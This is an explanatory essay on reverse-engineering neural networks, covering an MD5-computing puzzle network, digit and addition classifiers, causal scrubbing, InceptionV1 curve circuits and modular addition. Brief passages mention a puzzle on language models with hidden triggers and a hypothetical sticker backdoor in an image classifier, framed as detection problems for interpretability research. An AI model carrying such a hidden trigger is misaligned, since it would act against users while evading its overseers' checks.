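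Alex now knew exactly what the rest of the network had to produce, but not how it did so. He spent hours tracing the dependencies of various sub-networks but couldn't understand any of them. He then rewrote the network as an integer program, a set of linear conditions on whole numbers, and had a solver look for an input that met the final test. Since a ReLU isn't linear, each one needed an extra variable to record whether its input was negative. The solver ran for a long time without finishing.

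He tried to make the problem smaller. In about 1,500 of the layers, 80 per cent of the neurons only passed a value along, so he merged them with their neighbours. He also merged neurons with identical inputs and removed ReLUs that could never receive a negative number. This cut the program from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish. He then calculated the largest value each neuron could reach and found that many could only be 0 or 1. That let him switch to a SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. After a day the solver had reduced 200,000 variables to 20,000, but it got no further.

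Finally, Alex considered the puzzle maker's choices. He reasoned that a solver could probably have cracked random weights, so the designer must have chosen a function that is hard to run backwards. Hash functions are the standard example, because recovering an input from its hash is impractical. A plot of the layers' widths showed 32 identical repeats, and ChatGPT told him that common hash functions use 32 blocks of computation. He ran some strings through the network, compared the outputs with several kinds of hash that ordinary software computed for the same strings, and found that only MD5 matched. The malware analyst who suspected Blowfish had made the same kind of check against a reference implementation.

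The clue that led him to MD5 was less exact than it sounds, because MD5 has 64 steps. Another solver counted 64 repeating sections and noticed their additions, shift amounts and constants, the kind of beacons that software analysts look up. The solver still spent about five of seven days trying to break what looked like a deliberately weak, made-up algorithm before checking existing ones.

Hashing also explains why the backward trace stalled. In a good hash function, nearly every part of the input affects every part of the fingerprint, so a trace from any of the 16 bytes spreads through most of the network instead of narrowing to a small circuit. Alex's simplifications were valid, but they preserved the hash function that made the problem hard.

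### A flaw that the makers had missed

The network matched MD5 on a few strings, but Alex found that it failed on inputs longer than 32 characters. He spent two days studying this failure, hoping it would help him reverse the hash. He had Google's Gemini write an ordinary MD5 program, recorded the values of its variables, and searched each of the 32 blocks for neurons with the same values. Once he had matched the neurons to the variables, he could follow a long input through the blocks to the point where the network departed from the algorithm.

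The fault was in the first seven layers, which compute the input's length in bits and should store it as four bytes, lowest byte first. An input of 48 characters has 384 bits, so the bytes should be 128, 1, 0, 0 (128 + 1 × 256 = 384), but the network stored 384, 0, 0, 0. The discovery didn't help Alex reverse the hash, so he wrote to Jane Street, which told him the bug was unintentional.

The explanation "this network computes MD5" would therefore have passed any number of tests on short strings, and even the network's designers believed it. Testing unusual inputs exposed the error, and matching the neurons to MD5's variables let Alex find where it was.

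The firm encouraged Alex to try once more. The biases contained the target hash, and the puzzle's hints suggested that the answer was two lowercase English words. He had already tried pairs from a list of the 10,000 most common words. Using a longer list, he found the answer, "bitter lesson", the title of a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton.

*Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* describes a much shorter method, which is to read the target from the last two layers and try likely phrases, ignoring the other 2,719 layers. But it appeared in May 2026, after the firm had explained the puzzle, and the first phrase on its list was the right one. The last two layers contain 16 target bytes, the length of an MD5 hash, but nothing there shows that they are one. The shorter method depends on knowing this, and Alex took days to discover it.

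### Casper's digit classifier

The second network came from Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT. He complains in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that interpretability researchers often test their methods on models and tasks they picked themselves. In February 2023 he therefore set two challenges in which solvers had to recover a secret labelling rule from a trained network.

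The first used MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Casper labelled each image 0 or 1 according to his rule and trained a small convolutional network, which scans images with small filters, to predict the labels. The network was right on 95.58 per cent of test images. Solvers had the network and the images but not the labels. Casper told them that one sentence could describe the rule and gave them a picture of a handwritten 1 that he said "may be helpful".

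Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both challenges, spending roughly 24 working hours on each before writing up and testing their solutions. They began at the output. The network's last hidden layer has 200 neurons, and the final layer turns their activations a into a logit for each label. Only the difference between the logits matters:

logit(1) − logit(0) = (w₁ − w₀) · a + constant

Here w₁ and w₀ are the final layer's weights for the two labels, so w₁ − w₀ is the one direction in the 200-neuron layer that determines the label.

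They then studied that layer as a whole, which is closer to middle-out work. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data varies most. Two directions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation, and the images plotted along them formed a V. Images labelled 0 sat at the corner and those labelled 1 lay along both arms, so the network was apparently giving the same label to two kinds of image.

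To find out what they were, the solvers generated an image that strongly activated each neuron. Some of the images looked like a 1 and others like a photographic negative of a 1. The first kind of neuron accounted for one arm of the V and the second kind for the other. Casper's clue image was at the far end of the first arm. The most extreme MNIST image on the second arm was a 0, which didn't help, but when the solvers inverted the clue image, the result, which they called the "anti-1", fitted that arm perfectly.

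Trial and error then led them to a score. For each pixel, they multiplied the image's value by the clue's value minus 0.5, and they added up the products:

s = Σ image × (clue − 0.5)

Their rule labelled an image 0 if s was between −17,305 and −7,762, and 1 otherwise. It matched 96.2 per cent of the network's labels.

Casper's actual rule used L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between two images' pixels. Images at a medium distance from the clue got a 0, and those that were very near or very far got a 1. This looks like a different rule but is nearly the same one. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and that a pixel in the clue, c, is exactly 0 or 1. For an image pixel x:

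|x − c| = c − 2x(c − 0.5)

If c is 0, both sides equal x, and if c is 1, both equal 1 − x. Summing over all the pixels gives a distance equal to a constant minus 2s, so a medium distance means a medium score. The two rules differ only at the clue's grey pixels, which handwritten digits have along the edges of their strokes. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had recovered the rule almost exactly, in a different notation.

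They may not have needed to look inside the network to do so. Casper regrets providing the clue image, because it allowed one person to find the rule just by playing with the model. He is confident the winners would have succeeded without the image.

### Why zeroing the neurons misled them

The solvers classified 48 of the 200 neurons as detectors of "1", 31 as detectors of "anti-1" and the other 121 as useless. They first tested this classification by setting detectors to zero. If a detector makes the network output 1, removing it should produce more 0s. But when they zeroed the anti-1 detectors, the network labeled almost every image 1.

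This happened because these neurons sit below zero when they detect nothing. If a neuron rests at −3 and rises when an anti-1 appears, setting it to zero raises it by 3, which resembles a partial detection. The solvers instead set each neuron to the lowest value it took on any image in the dataset. With this change, removing the anti-1 detectors reduced performance to chance on images resembling an anti-1 and barely affected images resembling a 1. Removing the "1" detectors had the opposite effect. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) points out that researchers often leave the choice of replacement value implicit.

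### Causal scrubbing

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's most demanding test was causal scrubbing, a method that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research described in *Causal Scrubbing* in 2022. It replaces a component's activations with the values they take on other inputs. Redwood Research prefers this to zeroes or averages because the replacements follow the component's usual distribution. They lose only their connection to the current input, and the analyst wants to test that connection.

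The analyst writes the hypothesis as a small diagram of a computation and specifies which part of the network corresponds to each step. A program then works back from the output. At each step, it replaces the corresponding activation with one from a random input for which the diagram gives that step the same value. It replaces any activation the analyst considers irrelevant with one from any random input. The program makes all these replacements together and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

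One hypothesis about the mail filter is that it blocks links from unknown senders and that only the neuron p matters. To test this, the program takes p for each message from another message that matches it on whether it contains a link from an unknown sender, and takes q from any message. If all eight possible messages are equally common, q is 1 half the time, so the scrubbed filter blocks each of the two messages containing a link from an unknown sender half the time. The real filter always blocks one of these and always passes the other. The two filters therefore agree on seven messages out of eight on average, which shows that the hypothesis is incomplete.

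But the result depends on the measure and the data. Both filters block one message in eight on average, so comparing only the share of blocked messages would show no difference. And if no message in the dataset contained the code word, q would always be 0 and the incomplete hypothesis would score perfectly. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method can test only what the available data allows, and that it can pass a hypothesis that overlooks a component that suppresses another.

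For the digit classifier, the solvers replaced each useless neuron's activation with its activation on a random image. They replaced an active detector's activation with its activation on an image with a similar score, and they replaced an inactive detector's activation with its activation on any image that should also leave it inactive. With all these replacements, 93 to 94 per cent of the network's labels stayed the same, provided "similar" meant within about 1 per cent. The strict version of the method allows swaps only between inputs with exactly equal values, so it would have ruled out most of these replacements.

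The network divides the images roughly in half, so guessing would preserve about 50 per cent of its labels. A score of 94 per cent is therefore about 88 per cent of the way from guessing to perfect agreement, which strongly supports the solvers' account of how the 200 neurons determine the label. But the solvers made all the replacements in that layer, so the test doesn't show how the earlier layers turn pixels into detectors of a 1. They had traced the network's own connections forward from the middle, while their evidence about the earlier layers came from generated images and a formula that fitted.

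Redwood Research had found that scores fall as hypotheses become more detailed. It tested hypotheses about a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance, on a scale where 0 is the result with shuffled labels. A hypothesis that specified what three attention heads send to the output, and where two of them get their information, recovered 88 per cent of performance. Adding where the third head gets its information lowered the figure to 72 per cent. The researchers also tested the standard account of induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. That account recovered only 35 per cent, and they had to add several pathways to reach 86 per cent.

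Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's creators, later wrote that such results had helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy, and he suspected that other researchers avoided the method partly because it made their explanations look bad. Barez and colleagues still list the method as one of the two popular ways of validating causal claims about circuits. However, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) used average values for its main checks and acknowledges that its circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, even though the researchers had trained the models to be easier to interpret.

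### A transformer that had not learned the rule

Casper's second challenge was a one-layer transformer that labels each pair of whole numbers from 0 to 112 as 0 or 1. His program for generating the correct labels was an untidy mixture of squares, square roots and remainders. The network was trained on half the pairs and reproduced 98.6 per cent of all the labels.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn looked first at attention patterns, patching and individual neurons, and didn't find the structure there. When they fixed every attention head to its average pattern, the network still gave the same answer for 92.9 per cent of pairs, so attention contributed little. They then applied PCA to the residual stream just after the attention layer and found the labels already almost separate. Two directions mattered, and the network answered 1 when the values along both were above a threshold. The MLP did little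 more than combine them. When they tested this explanation with causal scrubbing, the network kept about 94 per cent of its performance.

They never found Casper's program and argued that nobody could read it from the weights, because the network had memorised the shapes that the labels form on a grid of all the pairs and had filled in the gaps. Casper accepted this as a solution "with an asterisk". He considers it evidence against the idea that networks generally learn neat programs that an analyst can recover. He also notes that the solution doesn't explain why the network's errors cluster where the boundaries between labels are curved.

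### What the starting points contributed

The solvers of the MD5 network and the digit classifier started at the output and quickly learned what to look for, which was 16 target bytes in the first and a single direction in the second. Starting there got them no further than the last few layers. The solvers of Casper's challenges made most of their progress by moving to a layer where a simple plot separated the labels. The MD5 network had no such layer, and Alex could read its middle layers only after he knew which algorithm to compare them with. Nobody solved any of the three by building up from the first layer, although Alex worked forward from the input once he had a reference program.

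In the first two cases, the solvers relied largely on recognising something familiar, and the puzzle makers helped them. Alex knew that a person had built something solvable, and Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had a picture of the image that the rule depended on. The transformer had no familiar algorithm to recognise, but the solvers still explained most of its behaviour. An analyst who assumed that every network contains a neat program might have kept looking for one.

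The MD5 network is easier to understand than its size suggests. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes small networks that the Alignment Research Center trained on algorithmic tasks. The largest one that the center's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, and they have not managed to do the same for one with 432 despite substantial effort. Alex could make sense of some 2 million nodes because the MD5 network implemented a published algorithm with exact whole numbers and repeating blocks. An analyst can't expect any of these features in a trained network.

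Jane Street later set a puzzle on language models with hidden triggers. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, three people found the full trigger and behaviour of one of the three main models, and nobody fully solved the other two. Those contestants accessed the models through an API instead of downloading the weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

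Casper knew the rule behind the labels but not how his networks would carry it out, so he could judge the solvers' formula more easily than their account of the mechanism. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses 84 small transformers that avoid this problem. Each follows a known program, and researchers can trace its components back to the program's variables, yet its weights resemble those of an ordinary trained network. The benchmark gives an AI agent the location of each circuit and asks it to explain the components, 163 in all, so it tests whether the agent can explain a circuit but not whether it can find one.

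## Curve detectors in an image classifier: building up from the input

The fullest attempt to explain a trained network from the first layer up is the work on InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. It sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and has around 10,000 distinct neurons. In 2018 Chris Olah began working out how the behavior of individual neurons arises from their weights. He and his colleagues at OpenAI published the results in 2020 and 2021 in the Circuits thread, a series of short articles in the online journal *Distill*.

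Olah's 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, divided the job into understanding all the neurons and then understanding the weights that connect them. The first layer is the easiest place to begin because its weights apply directly to pixels. Once analysts have named its neurons, they can read the weights into the second layer, and so on upwards. Olah's team also examined neurons deep in the network without first explaining everything below them, so the project mixed approaches. But its most thorough explanation, of ten neurons that detect curves, goes all the way back to the input.

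### From edges to curves

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each neuron is a small filter that the network applies at every position in the image. The team sorted the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers into families such as lines, curves and colour contrasts.

| Layer | Neurons | Typical features | Main ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Edges at one angle (Gabor filters), colour contrasts | Pixels |
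| conv2d1 | 64 | Edges at one angle, whichever side is darker | Pairs of opposite edge filters |
| conv2d2 | 192 | Lines, corners, tiny curves | Short pieces of edge |
| mixed3a (3a) | 256 | Larger curves, small circles, triangles | Lines and tiny curves |
| mixed3b (3b) | 480 | Full curves, spirals, object boundaries, very small heads | Earlier curves, changes in texture and colour |

The second layer is a simple case of this. A first-layer filter might respond to an edge with light on the left and dark on the right. The reverse edge gives a negative value, which the ReLU turns into zero. But the first layer usually also contains a filter with the opposite weights, and a second-layer neuron with positive weights from both filters responds to either edge.

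Going through the layers in order also revealed families of neurons that nobody had been looking for. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes neurons that respond when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth. They seem to help the network find the boundary of an object in front of a blurred background. Researchers already knew of curve detectors in animals' visual systems, so they might have trained a probe for curves. They would have been much less likely to collect examples for a probe that detects a change from fine detail to smoothness.

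### How to read the weights between two neurons

The ten curve detectors in 3b respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. They get most of their input from smaller curve and line detectors in 3a. Before the ReLU, the value of a 3b neuron at position (x, y) is

z(x, y) = b + Σ w_c(i, j) · a_c(x + i, y + j)

Here a_c is the activation of earlier neuron c, and i and j run from −2 to 2. The sum covers all earlier neurons and all 25 combinations of i and j. So 25 weights connect each earlier neuron to each later one, and an analyst can display them as a five-by-five picture.

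*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows this picture for an early curve detector and a full curve detector with the same orientation. The positive weights form an arc, and the weights around it are near zero or slightly negative. The later neuron therefore responds to small curves at every point along a larger one. Suppose, to simplify, that five weights on the arc are 1 and the other 20 are 0. An image that activates the earlier neuron by 1 at all five positions adds 5 to the later neuron's value, and an image that does so at only one position adds 1. If the earlier detector responds to the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve bending the wrong way lowers the later neuron's value.

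The pattern rotates with the neuron's preferred orientation, so an analyst who understands one of the ten circuits also understands the others. The same is true of many of the neurons that feed them. This symmetry reduces the amount to explain by a factor of about 50.

The reading is still approximate. Each curve detector also has many small weights from other neurons, whose role the team did not work out. The 25 weights are also the product of two successive sets of weights, leaving out the ReLU between them.

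Weights in later layers can be read the same way. One neuron detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. Another circuit spans four layers and has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dogs' heads. The pathways inhibit each other before later neurons combine them. Olah reports that when the team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals facing right. This is good evidence that the network uses the detector as its weights suggest.

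### Checking that a curve detector detects curves

Errors accumulate in this kind of work because the analyst explains each layer using the names given to neurons in the previous one. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) therefore tested the curve neurons in several independent ways, studying neuron 379 in layer 3b in the most detail.

Feature visualisation starts from an image, often random noise, and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise the neuron's activation. The people who solved the digit classifier used the same idea. For the curve neurons, feature visualisation always produced curves, even when the researchers added a reward for varied images. Everything in such an image is there because it raised the activation, so the result is causal evidence. But the method finds only the most extreme stimuli, and a neuron might respond weakly to something quite different.

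To fill that gap, the researchers sampled dataset photographs from across the neuron's whole range of values. The photographs that activated it most contained curves in its preferred orientation, and those that activated it weakly contained curves that were too flat or slightly tilted. The lowest values came from curves more than 45 degrees off. However, many of the top photographs showed clocks, so these examples alone could have led an analyst to call 379 a clock detector. The researchers then multiplied each 3a activation by its weight into 379, which gives the individual terms of the sum above. Visualising these terms showed that the curves in the photographs were responsible for 379's activation.

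Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the neuron's activations, as curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves or images with no curve. The labels largely matched different levels of activation. After looking at hundreds of curves, he began to see afterimages and could no longer trust his judgement of the faint ones. The visualised terms revealed subtle curves that he had missed.

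Photographs aren't labelled with the orientation and radius of their curves, so the researchers also drew synthetic stimuli. Some of these simple drawings raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. The neuron still responded when the colour changed and across a wide range of radii, and it responded more strongly as the researchers rounded an angle into a curve. But changes in orientation or curvature that a person could barely see moved the activation by several standard deviations.

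A tuning curve plots a neuron's activation as a stimulus rotates. Each curve detector's tuning curve peaked around its preferred angle, and as one neuron's response faded, the next one's rose. Together the ten detectors covered most of the circle, leaving two large gaps and some smaller ones. Neurons that respond to two different orientations partly filled these gaps.

These tests are strong evidence that 379 responds to curves, but it is less clear whether it responds to anything else. The neuron is active in only 11 per cent of cases, and usually weakly. Strong activations are so rare that most of the images labelled as curves occurred when the neuron was weakly active or silent. The researchers attribute this partly to labelling errors and to the rarity of curves, and for the same reasons they didn't report what share of curves the neuron detects. Instead, they weighted each level of activation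 by how much it contributes to the neuron's average activation. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't rule out a rare second use.

### Writing the circuit by hand

The strongest check came from Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*. The team rebuilt the curve circuit the way programmers sometimes write a "clean-room" copy of a program, working from a description of what it does and using none of its code. In the team's account, edges form lines and small curves, and these form larger curves. Olah wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers according to this account, without training them or copying weights from InceptionV1. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters.

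The researchers then gave both networks the same synthetic curves, with a range of radii and orientations. The handwritten neurons responded approximately as the learned ones did, but they were less robust to differences in colour and texture, which InceptionV1 uses additional neurons to handle.

This is much better evidence than a plausible story about each neuron, because a serious mistake at any layer would probably have spoiled the curve detectors at the end. It shows that the algorithm the team described is enough to detect curves. It can't show that InceptionV1's neurons do nothing else, since the comparison used drawings of curves. Other inputs could reveal differences, as happened with the MD5 network, which matched a reference program until someone tried a long input.

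Explaining 50,000 parameters seems to contrast sharply with researchers' failure to fully understand some far smaller networks in *AlgZoo*. The difference is partly due to symmetry, which lets one explanation cover many neurons. The Circuits team also used a looser standard, which required only approximately reproducing the main behaviour.

### The cost of going neuron by neuron

In 2020 Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80 per cent coverage in early vision. If coverage means the share of neurons and early vision means the first five layers, the team understood roughly 850 of the 1,056 neurons there and about a quarter of the rest. He added that no human understood any non-trivial neural network.

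The researchers expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months. At one month for every ten neurons, all of InceptionV1 would take more than 80 years. They consider this the wrong way to estimate the time needed, because they had understood the basics of the curve neurons at first glance, and a few visualisations and photographs usually reveal a family's main function. They spent only a few minutes on many of the neurons in the first five layers. Working this quickly makes a catalogue feasible, but most of its entries then rest on much weaker evidence than the entry for 379, and the researchers described some of its families as categories of convenience.

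Some neurons are hard to label. One in a later layer responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single set of weights represents 25 possible connections that the analyst can't separate. This mixing isn't always inherited from earlier neurons. In one case the network had a neuron for cars alone, and the next layer spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues treat this as a case of superposition.

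Deeper layers take more work to analyse. Layer 3b has more than seven times as many neurons as the first layer, and its features are harder to describe. Some of its neurons seem to partly detect animal parts but still respond to many other things. One neuron in the next layer looked like a curve detector, except that it also responded at two other angles, which was puzzling. Photographs then showed that it detects the tops of cups and pans. The researchers concede that such labels involve judgement.

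The catalogue also doesn't show which features matter for a particular decision. An analyst with a complete description of the first five layers would know how the network detects fur and curves, but not whether it relies on either to distinguish a wolf from a husky. As with the unused neuron in the mail filter, the team could have spent months on a family with little influence on the final classification.

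### The catalogue after sparse autoencoders

SAEs offered a way to separate the meanings of neurons that had several. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained them on the same five layers and found curve detectors that filled gaps between the known ones, even though the original team had studied this family more closely than any other. One neuron that responded to curves in two orientations split into three features, one for each orientation and one for both. When Gorton trained SAEs with a stronger penalty on using many features, the combined feature shrank and the other two grew, which suggests that the combined feature was an artefact. Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents examples, so it doesn't establish how complete the new list is.

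Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, question whether there should be a list of curve detectors at all. They trained a dictionary whose entries are small groups of directions, so that one entry can represent a quantity that varies continuously. A single entry covered curves at every orientation. Its contribution to the activations, as a function of the angle θ, is approximately

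m(θ) = Σ (u_k cos kθ + v_k sin kθ)

where u_k and v_k are fixed vectors. The terms for k = 1, 2 and 3 account for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance. The second term has the same value for θ and θ + 180°, which explains why some curve neurons respond to opposite orientations. On this account the ten neurons and Gorton's features are both fragments of one continuous representation. The length of a catalogue therefore depends on the unit that the analyst chooses as well as on the network.

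Researchers have also extended the approach to vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used hand annotations of 6,600 SAE features, 200 from each layer of three models. It again found a progression from colours and lines to objects, and curve detectors that together covered all angles. Features in the middle layers were harder to interpret than those at either end.

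To explain a particular classification, however, the researchers traced backward from the output. They chose the features in the last layer that mattered most to the predicted class, then the features in the preceding layer that most affected those, and so on through the earlier layers. They used the annotations to name the features the trace selected. On a faithfulness scale where 0 is an empty circuit and 100 is the full model, the resulting circuits scored between 82 and 94, compared with 27 to 30 for random circuits.

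A circuit made of named features may not be a sufficient explanation. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested circuits in CLIP, a model that matches images to text. When the researchers kept only a circuit's features and ablated everything else, the circuit did no better than a random one of the same size. Restoring features from outside the circuit didn't recover the random circuit's performance, so the original circuit's features seem necessary. CLIP was also one of the three models in the annotation study, where circuits scored 82, but the two studies used different targets and ablations.

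Language models require far more work. Sharkey and colleagues cite a GPT-4 dictionary with 16 million entries, and a person who spent one minute on each would need about 130 working years. Other researchers have tried to simplify the network itself by training transformers with most of their weights set to zero. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates that work and gives four lines of evidence that the pruning method used in it produces misleading circuits. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) return to studying the weights, on the grounds that researchers know much more about the representations in networks than about the parameters that compute them.

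### Looking for a rare, harmful behaviour

Suppose someone had trained InceptionV1 to classify any photograph containing a small yellow sticker as a school bus. If a single neuron detected the sticker, an analyst cataloguing the network's neurons would have a good chance of noticing it. Feature visualisation could produce an image of the sticker even if no photograph in the dataset contained one, and the analyst could read the neuron's weights even if it never activated. An analyst tracing back from an output would first need a photograph that the network had misclassified because of the sticker.

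The sticker signal would be harder to find if the network spread it over neurons that mainly detect something else. Suppose one of these neurons has an average activation of 10 and reaches 1,000 when it detects a sticker, which happens once in a million images. The sticker then contributes 0.001 to the average, or 0.01 per cent of it. The measure that the researchers applied to neuron 379 would not reveal this second use. Feature visualisation might, but only if it didn't settle on the neuron's main stimulus first. The weights involved could also be among the many small ones that the team left unexplained.

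Even a correct entry might not raise suspicion, because "yellow square" would look as harmless as hundreds of other colour and shape detectors. The harm comes from the detector's effect on the school-bus output, so the analyst would have to trace that effect through the later layers, where the team understood only about a quarter of the neurons. The behaviour might also have no dedicated feature and depend instead on an unusual combination of ordinary ones, each with an accurate and unremarkable description.

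## Modular addition in a small transformer: one input reading, two possible algorithms

The Circuits team could often work out what a neuron in InceptionV1 did by looking at the features that fed into it. Research on small networks that add numbers shows a limit of this approach, because two such networks can represent their inputs in the same way and still seem to add them by different methods.

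Modular addition means adding two numbers, dividing by a fixed number and keeping the remainder. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) divided by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs but failed on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it began to get nearly all of them right. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

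### Waves in the embeddings

The network looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each input number. Nanda and colleagues ordered the embeddings by input number, from 0 to 112, and applied a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves. A wave of frequency k rises and falls k times over the range. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable strength, and the rest of the network made significant use of only five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

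A cosine and a sine of the same frequency place each number on a circle. The number a has the coordinates (cos wa, sin wa), where w is k/113 of a full turn. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. The network has only the coordinates, but two standard identities give the coordinates of the sum:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

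A third identity scores each possible answer c:

cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) · cos wc + sin w(a + b) · sin wc

The score is 1 if c is correct and lower otherwise. Take 100 + 20 at frequency 14, where each step of 1 is a turn of about 44.6 degrees. Leaving out whole turns, 100 is at 140.2 degrees and 20 is at 172.0 degrees, so

cos w(a + b) = (−0.768)(−0.990) − (0.640)(0.139) ≈ 0.67

sin w(a + b) = (0.640)(−0.990) + (−0.768)(0.139) ≈ −0.74

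The number 7 is at 312.2 degrees, which has the same cosine and sine, so its score is 0.67² + 0.74², or about 1.

One frequency is not enough in practice. Eight steps at frequency 14 make 112/113 of a turn, so 15 is almost in the same place as 7. The other frequencies separate them:

| Frequency | Score for 7 | Score for 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
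| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

The trained network gives the frequencies somewhat unequal weights, but the principle is the same.

### From products to logits

Circular embeddings suggest that the network adds angles, but they don't prove it. To find the products in the identities, Nanda and colleagues went to the other end of the network and examined the matrix that converts the MLP neurons into logits. It consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. They then measured what each direction picked up from the neurons as a and b varied. For the cosine at frequency 14, the two largest terms were

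44.6 cos wa · cos wb − 43.6 sin wa · sin wb

This is very nearly 44.1 times the first identity. The other nine directions fitted their identities about as well. In each of the ten, the expected term accounted for between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance. Most neurons also specialised in a single frequency. For 433 of the 512, a formula using sines and cosines of one frequency accounted for more than 85 per cent of the variance.

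The researchers then tested the explanation by removing parts of the computation and measuring the loss, a measure of error.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's output | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten directions from the MLP's output | 5.27 |

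Guessing at random would give a loss of about 4.7, so without the ten directions the network does worse than chance. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also significantly increased the loss, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the parts that the explanation requires improved the network's performance, probably because the rest was left over from memorisation.

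To find out when the mechanism formed, the researchers removed the five frequencies at successive stages of training and measured the loss on the training pairs. This loss began to rise after about 1,400 passes through the data, which means that the network was coming to depend on those frequencies. Its performance on new pairs didn't improve until about 9,400 passes, so tests of its answers alone would have missed the mechanism for thousands of passes.

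These results are strong evidence that the network computes waves in a + b, but weaker evidence of how it does so, because more than one algorithm can get from two points on a circle, one for a and one for b, to a + b.

### A second way to add on a circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which gives every token the same weight whatever the input. Both networks learned the task and placed their inputs on nearly perfect circles.

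Zhong and colleagues gave the name Clock to the method that Nanda and colleagues had described, and concluded that the network with ordinary attention used it. The Clock has to multiply a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. Ordinary attention can do this because a head multiplies each token's value by a weight that depends on the tokens. Constant attention can only add or average the two embeddings, so the second network needed another method. Zhong and colleagues named it the Pizza because it works with points inside the circle.

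The Pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' points on a circle. On a 12-hour clock face with hour h at 30h degrees, 10 + 3 = 1. The midpoint between the points for 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), in the direction of 15 degrees. The numbers 6 and 7 also add up to 1, and their midpoint is (−0.93, −0.25), in the direction of 195 degrees. Both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, as does the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 1. Each of the other sums has its own line. Doubling the two angles gives 30 and 390 degrees, which both point to hour 1.

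In general, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The MLP can double the angle without multiplying its inputs. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The difference |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by recording the MLP's output for every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) looked inside the MLP and explained the doubling as a form of numerical integration.

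The two methods give an answer c these scores:

Clock: cos w(a + b − c)

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre, is the Pizza's weakness. On the clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums are different. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close and get very low scores. Using several circles helps, because two numbers nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

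### Telling the Clock from the Pizza

The embeddings look the same in both cases, so Zhong and colleagues had to find measurements on which the two methods should differ.

*The Clock and the Pizza* first compares gradients, which measure how much a logit would change if one of the embeddings changed slightly. The Clock multiplies components of the two embeddings. The gradient of a product xy is y with respect to x and x with respect to y, so the Clock's two gradients should usually differ. The Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so its gradients should be the same for both inputs. The average similarity between the two gradients was 99.37 per cent with constant attention and 33.36 per cent with ordinary attention.

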